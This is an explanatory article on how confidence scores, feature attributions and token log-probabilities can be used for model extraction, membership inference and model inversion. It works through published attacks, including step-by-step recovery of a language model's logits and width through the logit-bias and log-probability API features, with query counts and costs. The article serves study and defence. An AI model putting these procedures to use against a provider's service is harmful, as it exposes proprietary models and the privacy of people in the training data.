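# Confidence Scores and Explanations as Channels for Model Extraction and Privacy Attacks

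## What do confidence scores and explanations tell a user, and an attacker?

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model returns with its answer to show how likely the answer is to be right. An explanation is a further output that shows which features of the input mattered and how much, or what would have had to be different for the model to give another answer. Companies and public bodies provide both so that people can judge when to rely on a model. Attackers can use the same outputs to copy the model (model extraction), find out whose records its developers trained it on (membership inference), or reconstruct private data (model inversion).

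There is now a separate literature on attacks that use explanations. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found 57 relevant articles from 2019 to 2024, and Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 attack studies in detail.

### From logits to probabilities

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It computes one raw score per class, the logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities. That step is usually the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

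p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

An image classifier with logits of 2 for husky, 1 for wolf and 0 for fox would return confidence scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full list of scores is called a soft label, and the top class alone, "husky", is called a hard label.

With two classes a single logit is enough. Take an imaginary loan model with three features (income, debt and years in the current job), each on a scale that makes their values comparable. The weights are 2, −3 and 1 and the intercept is −0.5:

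z = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in job − 0.5

approval probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The bank approves at a probability of 0.5 or more, which is the same as z of 0 or more. An applicant with income 0.5, debt 0.4 and years in job 0.3 has z = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4 and a probability of 0.40, a little below the threshold, so the bank refuses. Anyone who sees the probability p can calculate z = ln(p/(1−p)), which makes it possible to extract such a model by solving equations.

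The arithmetic that produces a probability doesn't guarantee that the probability matches how often the model is right, a property called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

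In their tests, an older 5-layer image network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer one was far too confident. On most datasets, this was corrected well by temperature scaling, a simple method that divides all the logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that newer families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so modern design does not by itself cause overconfidence. A user cannot tell from the score alone whether a model is well calibrated, so somebody has to check its scores against known outcomes.

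### What explanations contain

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to one answer. The simplest kind is the input gradient, the rate at which a class score changes when a feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel of an image, dropped the signs, and kept the largest value where a pixel had several colour channels. The resulting saliency map is brightest where a small change would move the score most. They introduce the idea with a linear score, in which the size of each weight gives its pixel's importance. The loan model is also linear, so the gradient of z is (2, −3, 1) for every applicant.

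SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and shares it out among the features. It starts from the average output and adds the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, and the method averages those credits over every possible order of adding them. The credits sum exactly to the difference. For a linear model with independent features the whole procedure shrinks to weight × (value − average value). With some made-up averages, the refused applicant's explanation looks like this:

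| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Debt | −3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Years in job | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The average z is 0.3, the three values sum to −0.7, and together they give the applicant's −0.4. Debt counted most against the application. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the intercept as the starting value, which is correct only if every feature averages zero.)

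*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME explains a prediction. The software makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of a picture. It sends each copy to the model and fits a simple linear formula to the answers, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Since LIME needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals, an outsider can also run it against a service that offers no explanations.

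A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. When a counterfactual tells a person what to change, researchers call it recourse. The refused applicant in the loan model would have reached the threshold with an income of 0.7 instead of 0.5, or with debt of about 0.27 instead of 0.4. Smaller changes to all three features at once would also have been enough. Which of these is "nearest" depends on the distance measure, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the closest one alone.

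### Who receives them

Operators, meaning the developers and staff who run a model, use confidence scores and explanations to catch mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host", and its accuracy on a fresh set of websites was 57.3%. Confidence scores have a more routine use in selective prediction, as in Guo and colleagues' example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low.

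Wachter and colleagues list three uses of an explanation for people affected by a decision: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would change the result next time. They knew that companies want to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and one attraction of counterfactuals was that companies could provide them without disclosing the model's internal logic. Later attacks make this less reassuring than it seemed in 2017, because a counterfactual reveals a point close to the line between approval and refusal.

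Auditors and regulators use explanations to check whether a model complies with the law. Ordinary customers can also get explanations through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send inputs to a hosted model and get answers back. Allana and colleagues note that many commercial platforms offer these customers feature attributions, although end users find them hard to understand. API access is the easiest place for an attacker to start, since an ordinary account may be enough.

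The person who sends a query, the person whose data it contains and the attacker may be different people. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to identify all three, because some attacks begin with an explanation that a service properly gave to one person and someone else later stole, intercepted or found on social media. Limits on the attacker's own queries do little to stop attacks that use a leaked explanation.

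### The three attacks and how researchers score them

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters, from its answers to queries. This threatens the model's confidentiality. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish thieves who want to use the model without paying to develop it from attackers who want a private copy on which to prepare a further attack, such as membership inference.

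An attacker's motive affects what counts as a successful copy. A thief may care only about task accuracy, the share of inputs that the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong. Functional equivalence, the strictest practical standard, requires the two models to return identical outputs for every possible input.

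A copy of the loan model can have 100% fidelity on decisions without being functionally equivalent to the original. For example, a copy with weights 4, −6 and 2 and an intercept of −1 always has double the original's z, so it approves and refuses the same people. But it gives the refused applicant a probability of 0.31, where the original gives 0.40. Researchers also count the queries a method needs, because one that needs 100 is a very different threat from one that needs 20 million.

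Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. It threatens the people behind the records. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker can query the model and must say which kind of record it received, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

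Most early papers reported the average success rate in this game, which Carlini and colleagues explain is misleading. An attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else has the same average as one that is right 50.05% of the time on any user. In a database of 100,000 people, the first attack exposes 100 with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

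They found the opposite problem in a real attack, which labels a record a member when the model gives a high probability to its correct class. The attack was right 60% of the time against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. Nearly all its advantage over guessing came from recognising images that the developers had not used for training.

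They propose reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members that an attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only, say, 1 in 1,000 non-members. In a group of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack that finds 5% of members at that error rate flags 50 members and one non-member, although its average accuracy is only about 52%. An attack with 60% accuracy on both groups flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so no single result is reliable. The measure has since become the convention. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a membership attack, uses it as a primary metric and treats the older summary over all error rates as supplementary.

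Model inversion means using what a model returns to reconstruct all or part of a private record, even just one hidden attribute such as a person's sex or race. Carlini and colleagues instead reserve the term for recovering the general features of a class, such as what its typical member looks like. The target may be a training record or an input that somebody has just submitted. In the second case, the danger exists even if the model never trained on that person's data.

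Researchers measure the success of inversion by the error in the recovered numbers, the similarity of the recovered image to the original, or the share of hidden attributes the attacker gets right. Averages can mislead here too. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a blurry face may still be recognisable, and that a small average error across a table can hide the exact recovery of its one sensitive column.

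An attack may do well because the attacker had a better algorithm or more background data, rather than because of the confidence score or explanation. Marginal leakage, meaning how much better the same attack does with an output than without it, is what matters when deciding what to release. Many of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed changed several things at once, so their headline results do not isolate marginal leakage.

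Differential privacy is a defence that adds random noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what an organisation releases. A model trained under such a limit reveals little about whether any particular record was in its training data, but outsiders may still be able to copy the model, and the limit does not cover new data that people submit to it.

### The conflict

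An explanation can help a supervisor spot a fault in a model. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of huskies and wolves on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME marked the parts of each picture that influenced the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and the fault was obvious, but the students could spot it because the explanations revealed the rule the classifier was applying.

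Confidence scores raise the same difficulty for the privacy of training data. A patient whose unusual scan gets a low score is referred to a doctor, but an unusually high score on one person's scan can be a sign that it was in the training set. Score coarsening, which means returning rounded numbers or only the label, gives both the doctor and the attacker less detail. In the loan model, a supervisor who sees the gradient (2, −3, 1) can ask whether debt should weigh three times as much as years in the job. A competitor who sees it learns all three weights, and needs only one applicant's data and approval probability to work out the intercept.

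## How do returned probabilities let an outsider copy a classifier?

If a model is simple enough, an outsider can calculate all its parameters from a few exact probabilities. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this on services from Amazon and BigML that let customers train models on their own data and query them through an API. Both services returned a confidence score with each answer, and Amazon's scores had 16 significant digits.

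### Solving for the weights

Models like the loan model are called logistic regressions. Suppose a competitor knows that the bank uses a model of this kind with three features, but doesn't know the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ or the intercept b. Each query returns a probability p, which gives the competitor one linear equation:

w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years in job + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

There are four unknowns, so four queries are enough. The simplest choice is one input with every feature at zero and three inputs with a single feature at 1:

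| Income | Debt | Years in job | Returned probability | Logit | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8176 | 1.5 | w₁ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0293 | −3.5 | w₂ = −3.5 + 0.5 = −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | w₃ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The zero input leaves only the intercept on the left-hand side. Each of the other inputs leaves one weight plus the intercept, so subtracting the intercept, −0.5, gives the weight. The competitor now has the bank's exact model and needed no data on any real applicant.

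Copying a logistic regression with d features takes d + 1 queries, regardless of how much training data it used. The attacker can choose the inputs at random, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others, and send them all in one batch. Tramèr and colleagues extracted two-class models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies made the same decisions as the originals on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents. A comparable attack that used only the labels needed about 50 times as many queries.

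With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, because each softmax probability depends on all the logits. The attacker can still use an ordinary optimiser to search for weights that reproduce the returned probabilities. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 530 queries gave a perfect copy, and half as many gave one that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test records. The method also worked on small neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. For one with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy with 99.96% fidelity.

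Amazon's service was more complicated to copy because, by default, it sorted each numeric feature into bins before applying the regression, and Amazon did not publish the bin edges. The researchers found each edge by varying one feature at a time until the returned probability jumped, then solved the equations as before. The service also accepted inputs with missing features and treated the missing values as zeros, which let the researchers isolate single weights, much as the four inputs do in the loan example.

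### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions, such as whether income is above £40,000, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence score, so an attacker has no smooth formula to solve. But the exact score can identify the leaf, and Tramèr and colleagues used this to map whole trees.

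For example, a lender's decision tree might approve an applicant with an income of £50,000 at a confidence of 0.873. The attacker resubmits the application with an income of zero and gets a refusal at 0.912, then with £100,000 and gets an approval at 0.951. The confidences differ, so these are three different leaves. The attacker repeatedly halves the gaps between the incomes and finds that the answer changes at £40,000 and £60,000, so the original leaf covers the incomes in between. The attacker does the same for every other feature, then explores each new leaf found along the way until none are left.

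The attack can miss a question in the tree when two leaves share a label and score. One tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and the copy agreed with it on 92% of test records. Incomplete inputs solved this problem. When an input lacked the feature that the next question asked about, BigML's tree stopped there and returned the label and score for that point, so the attacker could begin with an empty input and work down from the top. This method copied the steak tree perfectly, and on a tree of tax patterns with 318 leaves it cut queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

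The tests on the two services gave these results, and in each case the copy matched the original on all tested inputs:

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
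| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The two Amazon attacks cost $0.07 and $0.15. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts and informed the companies in February 2016.

### Training a copy on soft labels

Solving for the parameters quickly becomes impractical as neural networks get larger. The optimiser may find only weights that roughly fit the answers, and the number of queries grows with the number of parameters. Extracting the small network took five queries per parameter. At that rate, a network with 193 million parameters would need almost a billion queries.

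Attackers therefore use distillation. They collect inputs, send them to the original, store its outputs, and train a new network to reproduce them. Training reduces a loss, usually the cross-entropy −Σ p_k ln(q_k), where p_k is the original's probability for class k and q_k is the copy's. For example, the image classifier scored the photo at 0.67 for husky, 0.24 for wolf and 0.09 for fox. If the attacker has only the hard label "husky", the loss is −ln(q_husky), however the copy divides the remaining probability between wolf and fox. With all three probabilities (the soft label), the loss is lowest when the copy returns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attacker also learns that the original scores this dog as more like a wolf than a fox. Researchers call this information about similarity between classes "dark knowledge".

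Jagielski and colleagues tested distillation on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker sent it about 130,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and trained a network on the returned probabilities. The copy's top five guesses included the right class for 84.8% of test pictures, compared with 83.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels. The gain reflects both a better labeller and the extra information in the probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities alone contributed.

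An attacker who has plenty of unlabelled data can copy a classifier with far fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary distillation with 250 queries gave a copy with 53% accuracy, compared with 95.75% for the original. A training method called MixMatch, which also learns from pictures the attacker never sent to the original, reached 88% with the same number of queries. This attacker already had all 50,000 of the original's training pictures and lacked only the labels, which is a generous assumption.

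All of these results measure how well the copy does the task. High fidelity to the original is harder to reach. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the original's exact training data and settings. Fidelity on test pictures was still only 93.4%, because the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the examples are chosen at random. When they fixed both, fidelity rose only to 93.7%, because small variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic still changed the result. On random inputs, fidelity was between 59% and 66%. More queries would not remove this randomness, so distillation is better suited to stealing a working classifier than to making an exact replica.

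### How much do soft labels help?

For logistic regression, probabilities cut the cost of copying by a factor of 50 or more. People often assume that they are just as valuable for copying neural networks, but recent comparisons with equal numbers of queries don't support this. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, both proposed defences against distillation, and both measured how well the attack works when there is no defence:

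| Study | Data | Queries | Original's accuracy | Copy from soft labels | Copy from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and Khojasteh | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.7% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Ullah and Khojasteh | CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 71.2% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% |

All three differences are within the noise, although both papers describe soft labels as far more useful for copying than hard ones.

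Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to overconfidence. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class a median score above 0.99999, leaving less than a millionth for the other nine classes combined, so its soft labels were practically hard labels. When they divided the logits by 4 before converting them to probabilities, the copy of the CIFAR-100 model gained 4.7 percentage points, but the copy of the CIFAR-10 model lost one point, presumably because there was little similarity information to bring out.

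An attacker who gets exact probabilities can do this softening alone, since the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker did not soften the scores, so the comparison may understate how much exact scores help on CIFAR-100. But Wang and colleagues' attacker did soften them, and the copy was still no more accurate than one trained on labels alone, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

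Soft labels may matter more when queries are scarce. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports better copies with soft labels than with hard ones, in tests that included budgets of 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Neither of the 2026 comparisons varied the number of queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries for this reason, and they decline to rank extraction methods across papers. The two CIFAR-100 results show why such rankings are difficult. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker sent twice as many queries as Wang and colleagues' but got a much worse copy, which agreed with the original on only 49% of inputs. However, it was also training a much smaller network.

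The same attack works on language models that answer multiple-choice questions, because each possible answer can be treated as a class. Wang and colleagues collected a 7-billion-parameter model's scores for the answers to 12,042 exam questions and trained three smaller models on them. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 51.1%, compared with 72.0% for the original model. Wang and colleagues did not report results for training on labels alone.

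### What is a copy good for?

The most obvious reason to copy a model is to avoid fees. BigML let a model's owner charge other customers for each prediction, so anyone who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions from the credit model would have saved money by copying it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that providers can lose money too. If a provider charges little for training and plans to recover the cost through prediction fees, a customer can train a model on a huge data set, extract it, and then make predictions without paying the provider.

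A copy also helps people get past filters for spam, malware or fraud. They can test variations of an input on the copy for as long as they like without alerting anyone, then use the one that works. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which even copies that agreed with the original about 80% of the time were enough to produce inputs that fooled it. With near-exact copies of small networks, Jagielski and colleagues found that every input that fooled the copy also fooled the original.

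The third use of a copied model is to carry out further privacy attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a model that recognised the faces of 40 people, then ran a known model inversion attack on the copy to reconstruct those faces. The results looked the same as reconstructions from the original model. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40. In some cases the copy itself contains private data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, stores some of its training examples among its parameters. When the researchers solved for the parameters of one such model, trained on handwritten digits, they recovered recognisable images from the training data.

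### Where copying remains expensive

Exact copies of neural networks are possible, but so far only under narrow conditions. Jagielski and colleagues extracted networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. If the attacker moves along a line through the space of inputs, the logits follow straight segments with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The attack has four steps:

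1. Find a kink for every hidden unit. Two queries near each end of a stretch give the slopes there, and the point where the two lines cross is the likely kink, which one more query can check.
2. Compare the slopes on the two sides of the kink in each input direction. The differences give the relative sizes of the unit's weights.
3. Send further queries to settle which weights are positive and which are negative.
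4. Solve for the output layer with ordinary least squares.

Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and copying one with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million. The copies agreed with the originals on 100% and 99.98% of test images. But the attacker needs the raw logits to 64-bit precision, and in deeper networks it is hard to tell which layer a kink comes from, while small errors in one layer grow in the next. Some networks take too many queries to copy even with perfect logits. Jagielski and colleagues construct one type that returns zero almost everywhere, so the attacker must search for the tiny region where it doesn't. For 8-bit images, a network of this type with just 12 hidden units can require around 4 billion queries. Nobody would train such a network for practical use, but it shows that no method can copy every network with few queries.

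Later researchers have tried to recover parameters from labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the attacker knows the number of layers and units and can submit any input. Labels still can't determine the logits, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the labels unchanged, as with the doubled copy of the loan model.

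For distillation, the attacker needs a good supply of inputs as well as a query budget and computing power. Image generators have made a lack of real photographs much less of an obstacle. In the 2025 diffusion-model study, five older methods that generate queries from scratch produced copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier that were only 10.7% to 13.4% accurate on a small budget of 5,000 queries, when guessing would give 10%. With pictures from an image generator, the same number of queries produced a copy that was 88.8% accurate, compared with 93.9% for the original.

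Lacking real data can still be an obstacle to copying a model that works with other kinds of data. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) covers graph neural networks, which make predictions about items linked in a network. One attack without real data sent 13,752 queries, and in six of ten runs the copy gave the same answer for every input. Average fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original, was 44%, slightly below the 47% the attack reached with 687 queries.

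## What do token probabilities reveal about a large language model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. Some companies let customers see the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

The methods that recover small networks exactly do not work on large language models. Jagielski and colleagues found kinks by moving an input smoothly along a line, which is impossible when the input is a list of tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) starts from the last layer instead. That layer is a plain matrix multiplication, and an outsider can recover most of the information about it from the model's outputs.

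### Why the outputs reveal the model's width

By the time a prompt reaches the last layer, the model has condensed it into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. The number h is the model's hidden size, or width. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token and h columns:

logits = W × hidden vector

The openly released LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. Each model therefore computes its 32,000 logits from at most 8,192 numbers, so it cannot produce almost all of the possible lists of 32,000 logits.

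Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2. The numbers in brackets are the hidden vectors for three prompts:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A (2, 1) | Prompt B (1, 2) | Prompt C (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| car | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| bus | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

An outsider sees only the logits in the last three columns. Column C is column A minus column B, so it adds no new information. Any further prompt would also add none, because two numbers determine every logit in a column. The rank of the table is the number of independent columns. Here it is 2, and for a real model it cannot exceed h. Once the attacker has sent slightly more than h varied prompts, the rank normally equals h.

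Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that breaks a table into independent patterns and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The toy table's singular values are 5.20, 3.00 and 0. In a real table the zeros become tiny positive numbers, so the attacker looks for where the values suddenly drop.

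Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models. For Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048. They report that the attack estimated the width to within 1 for five of the six models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same calculation almost recovers W. It gives the attacker W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. In the toy case, columns A and B together are W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know that matrix and can't work it out from the logits, because doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a standard transformer, the usual design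 for language models.

### From five log-probabilities to every logit

No commercial API they knew of returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that the customer can add to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to ban certain words or to steer what the model writes. Together, the two features gave access to everything:

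1. Send a prompt with no bias and note the most likely token, say "Paris".
2. Send it again with a large bias, say 20, on four other tokens. These four and "Paris" now fill the top five.
3. For each of the four, take its log-probability, subtract that of "Paris", and subtract the bias.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until none are left.

If the API returns −1.5 for "banana" and −11.5 for "Paris", the result is −1.5 + 11.5 − 20 = −10, so the original logit of "banana" was 10 below that of "Paris". The softmax divisor is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out. The attacker learns only the gaps between logits, but these are enough for the rank calculation.

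A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. An attacker who wants only the width needs far fewer, because the logits of slightly more than h tokens for each prompt are enough.

A provider can return less and still leave the attack possible. Suppose the API returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias other than −1. Lowering some other token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase reveals how likely the other token was. With no log-probabilities at all, the attacker can raise the bias on a token until it just becomes the model's output, and the bias needed is the gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues measured how well these variants recovered logits:

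| What the API returns (with logit bias allowed) | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No log-probabilities, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No log-probabilities, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at the same time, along with a way to recover full outputs using fewer queries. In the toy model, the logit for "car" is always the sum of those for "cat" and "dog", and the logit for "bus" is always their difference. Anyone who knows these rules can work out all four logits from two. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, they estimate that this cuts the queries for each further full output from 20,000 to about 800. Learning the rules takes many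 queries, but one person can do it and publish them for others to use.

### What the attacks recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got permission from OpenAI to attack five models that were on sale on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
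| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the matrix from ada and babbage and found it nearly identical to the real one after accounting for the unknown G. To keep the weights secure, they did not extract the matrix from the other three models, and they deleted the data afterwards.

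Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, for less than $1,000, and published a figure for it. The API could return any of several slightly different sets of probabilities for the same query, so they first had to sort the answers. To do this, they left two tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between them as a fingerprint.

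The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the count and widths are traditionally powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. An upper limit of about 4,650 is much better supported than the exact figure. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, but this depends on the same guess. They note that the total could be much higher if only part of the model runs for each token.

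OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack by Carlini and colleagues, to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues describe the changes as similar to the defences they recommend, which include removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, and refusing requests for both logit bias and log-probabilities. Refusing these combined requests makes the attack about ten times more expensive but does not stop it. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this extra cost, and warned that their own shortcut would lower the cost again. They knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that does not offer logit bias.

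### One layer is not the whole model

For the largest LLaMA model, W contains 8,192 × 32,000 numbers, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion parameters. Someone who has W but none of the earlier layers can't turn a prompt into a hidden vector, so they can't generate text. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. They say that stealing W has no immediate practical consequences.

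The attack reveals a model's width, which companies choose to keep secret and which is usually a good indication of the model's total size. The recovered layer might also help with later attacks. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether any of this is worse than what distillation already allows. A competitor who wants a working product would learn far more by training on the model's answers, or on its reasoning traces where the provider shows them.

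Finlayson and colleagues also argued that providers should not fix the weakness, because customers can use it to check what they are paying for. The set of outputs that a model can produce works as a signature. An output from one saved version of a small open model, Pythia-70M, matched that version's signature but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. An outsider who compares outputs over time can therefore detect an unannounced update and sometimes tell what kind it was. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, it has probably retrained the whole model. The same test could expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, although the company could evade it by retraining the model slightly.

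These benefits and the harm both seem real but modest. The stronger reason for a provider to worry about full outputs is that they also contain information about the prompt.

### Which OpenAI models still return log-probabilities?

OpenAI has retired ada and babbage, and has set shutdown dates of 28 September and 23 October 2026 for the two dated versions of gpt-3.5-turbo that the researchers attacked. But its API still has both features they used. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its main interfaces, users can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position and set a logit bias from −100 to 100, though support varies by model. The token limit is four times what it was in 2024.

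The newest models that reason before answering are more restricted. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning:

| Model | Can it run without reasoning? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
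| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log-probabilities. It gives no reason, so it is unclear whether extraction attacks influenced the decision. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which followed on 17 November, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

Users reported their own tests of slightly older models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned log-probabilities when reasoning was off. Requests to GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for two or more alternatives per position often failed with a server error, though one user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. The errors looked more like a fault than a policy, since OpenAI has a separate message for requests it does not allow.

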